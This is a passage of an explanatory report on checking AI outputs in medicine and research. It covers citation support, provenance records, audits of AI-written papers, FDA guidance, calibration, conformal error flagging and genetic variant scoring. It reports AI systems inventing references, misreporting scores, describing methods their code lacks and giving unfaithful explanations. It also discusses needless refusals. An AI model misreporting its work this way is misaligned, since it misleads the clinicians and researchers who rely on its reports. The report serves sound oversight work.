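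*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved questions in biomedicine, shows that a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Almost all the citations pointed to real papers or trials, but one AI judge rated 15.9% of these as not supporting the claim, and another rated 10.6% that way. Of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations, 41.2% fully supported the claim and 45.8% partly did. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

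Several citations can also come from the same study, since a large trial often produces many papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI checkers give papers from the same trial too much credit, as though each were separate support. A reviewer who sees four references beside a claim should find out how many studies they represent.

### Sources that are outdated or about other patients

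Sometimes the source supports the claim but no longer applies, or never applied to this patient, as with the seven-day course of nitrofurantoin. Fewer studies measure this failure, partly because a checker has to know the current guideline and the patient's circumstances as well as the cited text.

In the cardiology audit, 37 of the 606 flagged claims (6%) matched a different version of the guideline from the one in the collection. Many flags repeated the same error, so Masimov and colleagues also grouped the genuine errors into 59 distinct ones, six of which applied a correct statement to a wider or narrower group of patients than the guideline does. Both figures come from flagged claims only, so a clinician cannot use them to estimate how often an AI answer contains such an error.

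An automated checker can have the same problem. If a hospital forgets to update its guidelines in the software, the checker will reject current advice and approve old advice. The hospital therefore needs someone responsible for replacing each guideline when a new version comes out.

### Sources that the model did not use

A model can also cite a suitable source that had no influence on its answer. Windisch (2026) tested for this in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* by asking GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal, and varying what the models could read.

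| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% to 97% |
| Title only | 79% to 88% |
| The paper's DOI (its identification number) only | 63% to 67% |
| Abstract rewritten to reverse the result | 96% to 99% |
| Reversed abstract with the real DOI | 95% to 99% |

Answering "yes" every time would have been right for 58% of the trials. The models did better than this when given only an identification number, which suggests that they had memorized some of the trials or learned patterns such as which journals tend to publish successful ones. The title-only scores are harder to interpret because titles sometimes reveal the result. A correct answer about a paper therefore doesn't prove that the model read it.

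The last two rows, where "accuracy" means agreeing with the altered text, are reassuring because the models nearly always followed an abstract that clearly stated a result, even if the real trial had ended differently. But the models only had to give a one-word answer about a text they were given, so the test doesn't cover a model that writes a long answer from memory and adds references afterwards. A hospital or laboratory could run a similar test on its own system by changing a number in a copy of a source and checking whether the output changes.

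Asking the model why it gave an answer is a weaker test. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested models on 30 medical exam questions and compared the reasons they gave for their answers with the details that actually changed those answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30. The estimates are imprecise and the models are now old, but a fluent explanation is still poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

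This failure matters less than the others when someone only needs to know whether a claim is true. In the procedure that Masimov and colleagues tested, the model writes first and the software finds passages later, so none of the passages influenced the first draft. A passage can still justify the claim, but it can't explain why the model made it or show that the model will get the next case right.

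### What a provenance record must hold

The record from step 5 should let someone reconstruct the output months later. For the bladder infection answer, it would contain:

- Inputs: the GP's question and the patient data that the system received, with dates.
- Model version: the exact model and settings, since vendors often change models without changing the product's name.
- Prompt: the full instructions, including any that the vendor added and the GP never saw.
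- Sources: the passage for each fact, with the guideline's section and version.
- Checks and edits: the verdict on each fact, and every change, such as "seven days" to "three days," with who or what made it.
- Acceptance: who approved the final text, and when.

Alu and Oluwadare would add a grade for the strength of each piece of evidence, so that a reviewer can tell a recommendation based on large trials from one based on expert opinion. They also want the log to capture the system's "inference steps." Given the results on stated reasons, such a log is reliable only for what the software can record directly, such as which passages it retrieved. A model's own account of its reasoning should be included only if it is labeled as the model's account. Alu and Oluwadare have proposed this design but have not built or tested it.

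A full record contains private medical information, so a hospital has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Five principles for research teams

In research, an AI output often becomes the input to a colleague's work, so a record helps only if the team agrees on what to do with it. *TRACE* proposes five principles for this, whose initials form its name. For example, an AI agent might analyze a drug screen and discard 14 of the 384 samples because their signal was weak.

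- Track records: The team keeps the scientist's original instruction, the agent's decision to discard the samples and the reason for it.
- Review against sources: Someone compares the reported result with the raw measurements and writes down what they compared.
- Accept independently: The agent that did the analysis cannot approve it. A researcher, or another agent with a researcher's authorization, accepts it, returns it or refuses it, and the researcher stays accountable.
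- Control transitions: The result stays in a separate folder until someone has checked it and allowed it into the shared data.
- Evaluate corrections: If discarding the samples was a mistake, the issue stays open until the team has rerun every analysis that used the same rule and confirmed that the fix worked.

The last principle is easy to neglect. People tend to fix the table where they noticed the error and forget the others that came from the same code.

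The principles come from software engineering, where teams have long combined the work of many people and machines. The researchers used AI models to screen 9,423 publication records and extract practices that could carry over to research. They arranged the resulting 2,139 practices, drawn from 617 papers, under the five headings. The headings are partly a matter of judgment. When a second model grouped the same practices, only 61% of those under a heading stayed under the same one. The researchers have used the system themselves and taught it in workshops, but they have not yet tested whether it improves research. They plan a pilot study comparing teams with and without it.

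### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

Some AI systems now carry out a whole computational project and write the paper. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard for such papers called Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim must have a recorded link to evidence, and as Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, put it, that evidence must also genuinely support the claim. The kind of evidence depends on the claim:

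- A citation needs a real publication whose content matches the description.
- A number needs a recorded result, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A description of a method needs code that does what the paper describes.
- A conclusion needs to follow from the numbers and methods.

The Google team built a system called ScientistOne to meet this standard. It retrieves each reference from a database and attaches a source to every factual claim before it writes the final text. The team then audited 75 papers on five problems in computer engineering, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other systems.

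| System | References that do not exist | Reported score reproduced | Method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Passing one check is weak evidence that a system will pass the others. DeepScientist reported its scores accurately but invented a fifth of its references. Sakana's system invented no references, but one of its papers reported a score of 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different experiment in the same project. Sakana's result in the last column is less informative because the system was a poor fit for these tasks.

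The team also traced 639 numbers from ScientistOne back to the experiment logs, and 98.1% matched. Most of the 12 failures were errors by the checking software. The system's one mismatch between method and code was more serious. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, while the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and Pfister's summary on Google's website gives that phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote, but the results in the full paper attribute it to ScientistOne.

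The results are good evidence that a system can avoid invented references if it retrieves every source instead of recalling it. They are weaker evidence that ScientistOne outperforms other systems in general, since the same team designed ScientistOne and the audit. Vague praise such as "near-optimal" also got past its checks. None of the audited papers involved a biological experiment, where a log can show what an instrument recorded but not whether someone mislabeled the tube.

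### Audit trails for biological design

Biologists use AI tools to design new proteins and DNA sequences, then order the DNA from companies that make it. These companies cannot easily tell whether a customer designed a sequence for a safe purpose. The notes that come with a design are easy to alter, and each tool keeps them differently.

*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research organization RAND, would have all such tools keep a common record of how a design came about. Each entry would include a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would break the sequence of codes. The computer's hardware would sign the record, which would be kept in a log that allows additions but not deletions. Other industries already use all these techniques.

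The researchers think the harder problems are institutional. Nobody yet runs the shared infrastructure, the extra work would fall more heavily on some laboratories than others, and few institutions have staff who could read the records and act on them. They recommend settling who would govern the system before spending more on the technology, and suggest that DNA companies begin with a voluntary trial. The signatures can show that nobody altered a record after a tool created it, but if a user gave a false purpose at the start, the record will preserve it.

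### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its AI agents had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a series of repeated DNA sequences. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but its function is unknown. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, and that Anthropic said they had "only high-level direction from our scientists."

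Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the announced discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reported that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and later shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about them with Claude. He said his team had connected the enzymes to the repeated sequences more than a year before the announcement, with help from the same 2022 data set that Anthropic's agents retrieved.

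Mestre thinks information about the work may have entered Claude's training data, but he finds it more plausible that people with prior knowledge guided the search more than the announcement suggested. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work.

Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the link to the repeated sequences as new. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. Research groups often reach the same result independently, and Mestre accepts that this could be a coincidence.

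Each side's records provide only part of the answer. Mestre's dated drafts and messages, some of which the Times reviewed, can show what his team knew and when, but not whether any of it reached Anthropic's agents. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes to start from and did not publish the exact prompts. If they released the prompts, the agents' logs and their reasons for choosing those five enzymes, outsiders could judge how much people steered the search. Even complete logs would not show what the model had learned in training. To determine that, outsiders would have to inspect Anthropic's training records.

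The answer also affects how strong the evidence is. If the agents worked independently, two groups have noticed the same pattern, which makes it more likely to be real, although both relied partly on the same data. If the agents drew on Mestre's work, the second finding adds much less.

### Why tracing misses what an output leaves out

The corrected bladder infection answer has the same kind of gap as the chest-pain note. Every fact in it has support, but it leaves out the guideline's recommendation to tell the patient to seek help if her symptoms get worse or don't start to improve within 48 hours. Tracing checks only the statements in an output, so it doesn't detect the omission and the answer passes.

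Correction can add to the problem, because a vaguer claim is easier to support. Masimov and colleagues grouped repeated flags into 160 distinct claims and found that the software had weakened 36 of them until the checker stopped flagging them. In 17 of those 36 cases, the original claim had agreed with the guideline. Vladika and colleagues found that checking made every model's answers more faithful to the sources but improved only some models' scores on a broader rubric.

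To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source, such as the recording of a visit. For an AI-written research paper, this means searching the experiment logs for failed runs that the paper does not mention.

Checking an output for omissions takes more judgment than tracing its claims, because most of a guideline is irrelevant to any one patient and someone has to decide what should be included. AI judges are poor at noticing omissions, so a practical compromise is for a clinician to list in advance the few items whose absence could cause serious harm. For a bladder infection, the list might include pregnancy, allergies, kidney function and when to come back.

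## Setting limits on what an output may support

The corrected bladder infection answer is right for a woman who is not pregnant and whose kidneys work well enough. It is wrong for a man, who needs seven days of treatment, and it may become wrong for everyone when a new guideline comes out. Someone can trace the answer to its source and still misuse it in these ways, so the output also needs stated limits.

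Those limits should cover the question and population, the confidence attached, the action authorized, and the date or event that triggers a review. The table gives invented limits for the bladder infection answer and for a model's prediction that a new compound does not block the hERG channel in heart cells.

| Limit | Bladder infection answer | hERG prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question and population | First treatment for women who are not pregnant and have an eGFR of at least 45 | Small molecules similar to those in the model's training data |
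| Confidence | Every claim matches the guideline, but nobody has measured how often the system's answers are right | 0.6, from a model whose probabilities someone has checked |
| Authorized action | The software may draft a prescription. Only the GP may issue it. | The laboratory may test the compound in cells. Nobody may give it to a person. |
| Review | A new guideline or a new kidney result | A new model version or a contradictory laboratory result |

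Regulators already enforce limits on how companies act on AI outputs. In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and production records. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the letter requires an authorized person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output, but FDA has not explained how much review is enough or whether a tool with a good record needs less.

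### The FDA's credibility framework

The most developed regulatory approach to setting limits is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that submit AI results as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover drug discovery or tools that only help staff write documents. It has seven steps:

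1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The company's description of the context of use should include any other evidence it will use alongside the model. Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the bad results of a wrong decision would be.

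One of FDA's two hypothetical examples involves a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in the hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home instead. Nothing else informs that choice, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from medical care. The model risk is therefore high.

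In the other example, a model examines images of every vial of an injectable drug to check that it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. However, the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and its overall risk medium. The sampling reduces the risk without improving the model. How much weight the sample should get is debatable, since it is much more likely to reveal a fault in a whole batch than in one vial.

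FDA expects more evidence as the risk increases. It may request minimal information for a low-risk model and everything on its list for a high-risk one, including how the company chose its training data, how it kept the test data separate, and how uncertain the results are. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The draft calls for stricter performance criteria at higher risk but sets no numerical pass marks.

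When the evidence is insufficient, a company can test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, change the modeling approach, add controls, or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. Otherwise, it has to revise or abandon the proposed use.

### Present status

The guidance is not binding and was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development*. FDA does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the future of the agency's AI work uncertain, although the acting commissioner said this work remained a top priority.

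ICH M15 is a final international guideline on using models in drug development. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) reports that international regulators adopted it in January 2026 and that it explicitly covers AI models. The ten principles that FDA and its European counterpart published that month also include a clear context of use.

The same idea applies to evidence that doesn't involve AI. FDA keeps a database of cases in which it has considered alternatives to animal testing, such as organ chips. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* notes FDA's caution that including a method in the database does not mean it is generally approved.

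None of this settles what a treatment recommender in a hospital may do. For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA has published only a discussion paper, released in August (FDA, 2026). The paper suggests assessing these devices partly the way medical schools assess doctors, by testing their competence before they reach patients.

### When an output is good enough to act on

FDA's framework helps a company decide how much evidence to collect, but it does not give the probability at which someone should act. A short calculation gives that probability for a single decision.

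Let p be the probability that the output is right. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and a cost C if it is wrong, both measured against doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

p > C / (B + C).

In an example with made-up numbers, an AI system suggests that a compound will work against a patient's tumor, with p = 0.6. A laboratory could run a cheap assay on stored cells, for which B = 8 and C = 2, so the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2. A doctor could instead start an irreversible treatment that offers a small advantage if the suggestion is right and does serious harm if it is wrong. For the treatment, B = 1 and C = 9, so the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. The same output supports the assay, which has an expected gain of 4, but not the treatment,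 which has an expected loss of 3.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A doctor and patient therefore need to judge how many times worse a stroke is than a bleed, or the other way round, but they don't need to value either in any particular unit. Patients will differ on this, so the same output can justify treating one patient and not another.

Because acting is compared with doing nothing, B must include any harm that acting would prevent. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, B includes the reduced risk of a stroke, which lowers the threshold.

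The doctor often has a third option, which is to check the suggestion first. With p = 0.6, the treatment isn't worth starting without a test, so the expected gain is zero. A perfect test would let the doctor treat only the 60% of cases where the suggestion is right, for an expected gain of 0.6. The test is worth doing if its burden is less than that gain, although real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less.

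This rule is one answer to the question about thresholds in Traceable Trust. C plays much the same role as decision consequence in FDA's model risk, but model risk has no counterpart to B. Two models whose errors would be equally harmful get the same consequence rating even if one would benefit patients far more. The rule also treats the output as the only evidence, whereas genetic laboratories give a variant prediction a graded weight and combine it with other findings.

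### Whether the stated probability is right

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that outputs with a stated probability of 60% are right about 60% of the time. Suppose a system gives its treatment suggestions a probability of 0.95, but only 70% of them are right. This exceeds the 0.9 threshold, so the doctor treats. The true expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9, a loss of 2.

To check calibration, a team collects cases with known answers that the developers did not use to build the model. It groups the outputs by stated probability and counts how many in each group were right. Here is a constructed result for 1,000 outputs:

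| Stated probability | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 300 | 66 | 22% | 2 points |
| 0.60 | 400 | 232 | 58% | 2 points |
| 0.95 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 25 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of outputs, is 8.9 points. This average doesn't show that the system is reliable enough for deciding on the assay but badly overconfident where the doctor would decide on treatment. Similarly, the average gap for PrISM, the Danish screening model, is about 4%, but the gap could be larger near a clinic's threshold. A team should therefore look most closely at the probabilities around its own threshold.

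It also needs enough cases there. With 300 outputs, the 70% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. With 20 outputs, the margin would be about 20 points, and the team could say little about whether the system was safe to use. FDA asks companies to compare predictions with observed results on independent data and to give confidence intervals for all performance estimates.

Good calibration in one hospital may not carry over to another with sicker patients, and a system can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about people over 80. A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. In Windisch's test on 250 cancer trials, a model that gave every trial a 58% chance of success would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in identifying which trials succeeded.

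Some systems attach a number or label that looks like a probability but isn't one. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner's proposed format for recording the basis of an AI answer, separates the confidence a system declares from a "grounded" confidence computed from recorded signals. In one version, an answer can be labelled "stable" with a grounded confidence of 0.65 if it also meets minimum scores for evidence, coherence and attribution. None of these scores is a measured chance of being right, so comparing them with a threshold of 0.9 isn't valid. Ozturk and Aydiner warn against treating the labels as decision boundaries. If a system cannot measure one of the signals, the format requires it to record that fact and the reason instead of entering zero or a default score.

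### When a system should decline or qualify an answer

A system should hold back when its evidence does not support the answer a user wants. Ozturk and Aydiner list five such situations: the evidence is missing, insufficient, inaccessible or in serious conflict, or the request is outside the system's scope. Depending on the case, a good response declines the unsupported part, weakens the claim to match the evidence, describes the conflict, or refers the matter to a person. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not excuse an unsupported claim.

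A system that declined every question would never overstate its evidence, but it would be useless. *The Knowledge Layer Model* therefore pairs two measures. For each category c of question that calls for a limit, the rate of correct limiting is b_c/B_c, where B_c is the number of test questions in the category and b_c is the number the system limited appropriately. The rate of needless limiting is a/C. Here C is the number of control questions, which have sufficient and consistent evidence, and a is the number of those that the system wrongly declined or hedged too heavily. (This C has nothing to do with the cost in the threshold rule.)

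Suppose a hospital tests a drug-dosing assistant on 100 questions that call for a limit and 100 controls. These results are constructed:

| Type of question | Example | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | No source gives a dose for infants | 18 of 20 limited correctly | 90% |
| Insufficient evidence | The only source is a report on four patients | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Inaccessible evidence | The kidney result will not load | 19 of 20 | 95% |
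| Conflicting evidence | Two current guidelines give different doses | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Out of scope | A user asks the assistant to approve a prescription | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Controls | The label gives a clear dose for this patient | 12 of 100 limited needlessly | 12% |

The assistant set the right limits on its answers to 75 of the 100 risky questions. Its main fault was that when guidelines disagreed, it usually picked one and did not mention the other. The hospital could fix that by having the software show both doses. Making the assistant more cautious about everything would also raise the 12% rate of unhelpful refusals, and a doctor who keeps getting those may stop reading the useful ones.

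The paper reports no completed evaluation of these measures, so nobody yet knows how real systems would score or how well human assessors would agree on what counts as appropriate. It leaves whoever deploys the system to decide what balance is acceptable. The threshold rule suggests that if a wrong dose would do far more harm than a needless refusal, the hospital should accept a higher a/C to get better results on the risky questions.

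A system often lacks information about what a user intends to do with its answer. Stating what the evidence is good enough for might be better than choosing between answering and refusing. For example, the system could output, "This supports ordering a kidney test, but not changing the dose."

### Limiting the errors that reviewers miss

A single probability isn't much use for a long medical summary with many separate claims. Conformal methods instead use past cases with known errors to set a score cutoff for flagging new cases, so that the rate of missed errors stays below a level chosen in advance. This limit holds even if the scores are poorly calibrated, although poor scores lead to more flags.

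Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built such a system for AI-written medical summaries. It leaves the text as it is and adds two kinds of flag. Red flags mark summary sentences that the source probably does not support. Blue flags mark source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. A doctor would need to check the blue flags to find the lost emergency instruction in the chest-pain note.

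To find the cutoffs, the researchers had GPT-5 label the errors in a set of summaries. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each sentence five times, and the software calculated the cutoffs from the average scores and GPT-5's labels. Only GPT-5-mini has to run on each new summary.

The guarantee for unsupported sentences limits the chance that a summary contains at least one that the software did not flag. The researchers set this limit at 15%. The software chooses the cutoff that produces the fewest flags while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) at or below 0.15, where n is the number of calibration summaries and k is the number that contain an unflagged unsupported sentence at that cutoff. With 350 summaries, k can be at most 51, since 52/351 is 14.8% and 53/351 is 15.1%. Adding one to k allows for the possibility that the next summary will also contain such a sentence.

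For omissions, the calibration procedure ensures, with at least 95% confidence, that the average share left unflagged per summary is also at most 15%. A sentence gets a blue flag only if it scores high enough for both importance and absence. The software must calibrate the two cutoffs together, because adding a second cutoff later could remove flags from real omissions. It starts with cutoffs that flag almost everything, moves toward stricter ones, and stops when it can no longer certify the 15% limit. With fewer than 19 calibration summaries, it can't certify anything and shows the doctor the whole source.

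### What the guarantee assumes

Both guarantees assume that new documents come from the same population as the calibration documents. A hospital that calibrates the system on radiology reports can't rely on the guarantees for discharge summaries.

The limits also apply only to the average over all documents. Suppose 90% of a hospital's notes are simple and 10% are complex. If 10% of the simple notes and 60% of the complex ones contain an unflagged hallucination, the overall rate is 15%. This meets a 15% limit, even though the rate is much higher for patients with complicated histories.

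A further weakness is that GPT-5's labels defined what counted as an error. The researchers compared these labels with those of two clinicians on 46 documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5's agreement with the clinicians on omissions was 0.80 for hospital summaries and 0.66 for consultation notes. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.85 and 0.72, so much of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to decide what belongs in a note. A hospital could calibrate on its own clinicians' labels instead.

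### How well CARE worked

Average rates stayed within the limit across five collections of documents. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of summaries contained an unflagged hallucination, and an average of 2.0% to 10.4% of omissions went unflagged. Bedi and colleagues report that the system flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had labeled as hallucinated.

Checking the flagged sentences gives the doctor more to read. For consultation notes, the software put blue flags on about 15 source sentences per visit, or 29%. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged 236 sentences per patient, or 66% of the source, which leaves the doctor rereading most of the record.

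The researchers also ran a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. Omission coverage rose from 50.4% without the system to 79.0% with it, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, which suggests they did not act on many correct flags. The study is too small to show how much the system would help in routine care, but the gap between coverage and detection is a reason to measure what reviewers do with flags as well as how many correct ones they receive.

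The 15% limit is the researchers' example, not a clinical standard. They suggest a lower limit where missing content would be especially harmful, as in a medication plan for a patient leaving the hospital. A stricter limit generally produces more flags, so choosing one again means weighing the harm of a missed error against the burden of checking.

### When limits expire

A limit that was right at launch can become wrong as patients change, laboratories switch suppliers, and vendors update models. For AI used in drug manufacturing, FDA recommends that a company write down in advance how it will measure performance, how often it will check, and what will trigger a retest. How closely the company monitors the model should depend on the risk.

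Some triggers are events, such as a new model version, a new guideline or the first use in a different clinic. CARE, for example, has to be recalibrated for each new setting. Other triggers depend on results. If a hospital checks 50 outputs a month that each carry a stated probability of 0.95, a well-calibrated system should get two or three wrong, and the chance of seven or more errors is only about 1%. Seven errors in a month would therefore be a sensible trigger. The overconfident system in the calibration example would average 15 and almost certainly reach the trigger in the first month.

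A fixed date is still useful, because event triggers work only if someone notices the event. While a review is under way, the hospital may be able to reduce the model's influence instead of switching the system off, for example by letting the model suggest which charts a doctor should read first but not what treatment to give.

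## How genetic variant classification limits the weight of AI predictions

Genetic laboratories use written rules that set how much a computer prediction can count as evidence. The basic rules date from 2015. Researchers have since worked out the probabilities these rules imply and measured how much evidence particular scores provide.

Suppose a man has a disease that thickens the heart muscle, and a laboratory finds a rare variant in a gene linked to it. This is a missense variant, meaning it changes one amino acid in a protein. Many missense variants are harmless. If this one causes the disease, his relatives can be tested for it, and those who don't carry it can stop having regular heart scans. If the laboratory wrongly concludes that the variant causes the disease, relatives who are still at risk may stop having scans too. When the evidence doesn't establish whether the variant causes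 the disease, the laboratory reports a variant of uncertain significance, or VUS.

AI models such as REVEL and AlphaMissense estimate how likely a missense variant is to be harmful. Their developers have published scores for nearly all possible missense variants, so a score is often available for a variant that no one has studied in a patient or a laboratory.

### The ACMG/AMP rules

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) wrote the rules for sorting genetic variants into five classes: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A laboratory checks each variant against 28 criteria, which cover evidence such as experiments, family studies and how common the variant is. Each criterion that applies counts as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong evidence, and the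 rules list which combinations are enough for each class.

Laner (2026) emphasizes in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* that the classes describe the variant rather than the patient. The man's variant could be pathogenic even if high blood pressure had caused his heart muscle to thicken.

PP3 is the code for computational evidence that a variant is harmful, and BP4 is the code for computational evidence that it is not. The 2015 rules let both count only as supporting evidence, the weakest level, and only if several tools agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) points out that many tools overlap, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The rules also named no score cutoffs, and laboratories often used the cutoffs that the tools' developers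 suggested.

### The odds behind the rules

The committee did not use Bayes' rule when it wrote the guidelines. However, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, found that the guidelines fit it closely. In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × odds of pathogenicity.

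The last term is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the variant causes disease than if it is harmless.

The 2015 rules often let two pieces of evidence at one level replace one piece at the next level up. Since the odds of separate pieces multiply, each level must be worth the square of the level below. Tavtigian and colleagues set the odds for very strong evidence at 350, which gives 18.7 (√350) for strong evidence, 4.33 (√18.7) for moderate evidence, and 2.08 (√4.33) for supporting evidence.

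They also assumed a prior probability of 0.10, because a laboratory testing a panel of genes might find about ten variants in a patient, one of which is the cause. The prior odds are therefore 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. The new odds are the evidence's odds divided by 9, and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

| Evidence | Odds of pathogenicity | Odds after the evidence | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
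|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 0.23 | 0.188 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 0.48 | 0.325 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 2.08 | 0.675 |
| Strong and supporting | 38.9 | 4.32 | 0.812 |
| Strong and moderate | 81 | 9.0 | 0.900 |
| Very strong | 350 | 38.9 | 0.975 |

A variant is classified as likely pathogenic when the probability that it is pathogenic is at least 90%, and as pathogenic when that probability is above 99%. A prediction that counts as strong evidence raises the probability for the man's variant from 10% to about 68%, so it remains a VUS. The variant's absence from population databases usually counts only as supporting evidence, which raises the probability to 81%. To reach 90%, the laboratory still needs more evidence, such as an experiment on the protein or a study of affected relatives.

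The figures are correct apart from a small rounding discrepancy. Raising a probability from 0.10 to 0.90 requires multiplying the odds by exactly 81, but a very strong value of 350 gives 80.9. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* therefore uses 351.

Two of the 18 evidence combinations in the 2015 rules are inconsistent with the calculated probabilities that a variant is pathogenic. The rules call a variant pathogenic if it has two pieces of strong evidence, which give a probability of 0.975. They call it only likely pathogenic if it has one very strong and one moderate piece, even though these give a higher probability of 0.994.

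*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker, 2020) replaces the multiplication with addition. Supporting, moderate, strong and very strong evidence of pathogenicity earn 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and evidence against pathogenicity earns negative points. Each point multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by 2.08. A variant with 0 to 5 points is classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), one with 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more as pathogenic.

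### How a score earns its weight

A REVEL score of 0.8 does not mean that the variant has an 80% chance of causing disease. To find out what such scores are worth, Pejaver and colleagues tested 13 tools on variants that laboratories had already classified:

1. They took 11,834 missense variants in 1,914 genes from ClinVar, a public database of classifications. They left out variants that they knew the tools had learned from.
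2. Around each score, they took a window wide enough to hold at least 100 of these variants and counted how many were harmful. ClinVar holds an unusually large share of harmful variants, so they gave the harmless ones extra weight.
3. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples to get a margin of error.
4. They placed each cutoff where that score and every more extreme one met the required odds, even at the cautious end of the margin.

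The windows matter because an average over all scores above a cutoff can look strong even if the scores just above it are weak evidence. The researchers then checked the cutoffs on 9,114 variants that laboratories added to ClinVar later. With one marginal exception, every range of scores for harmful variants provided evidence at least as strong as its label indicated.

Pejaver and colleagues replaced the 10% prior with 4.41%, their estimate of the share of rare missense variants in disease genes that are pathogenic. A lower prior requires stronger evidence to reach 90%, so the required odds rose to 2.41 for supporting evidence, 5.79 for moderate, 33.5 for strong and 1,124 for very strong. A "strong" score has therefore met a higher threshold than the 18.7 in the table. Still, odds of 33.5 would raise a variant's probability of being pathogenic from 10% to only 79%.

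Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the same method to AlphaMissense and two other new tools. These are the resulting ranges under the current levels of evidence:

| Weight | Points | REVEL score | AlphaMissense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for pathogenicity | +4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more |
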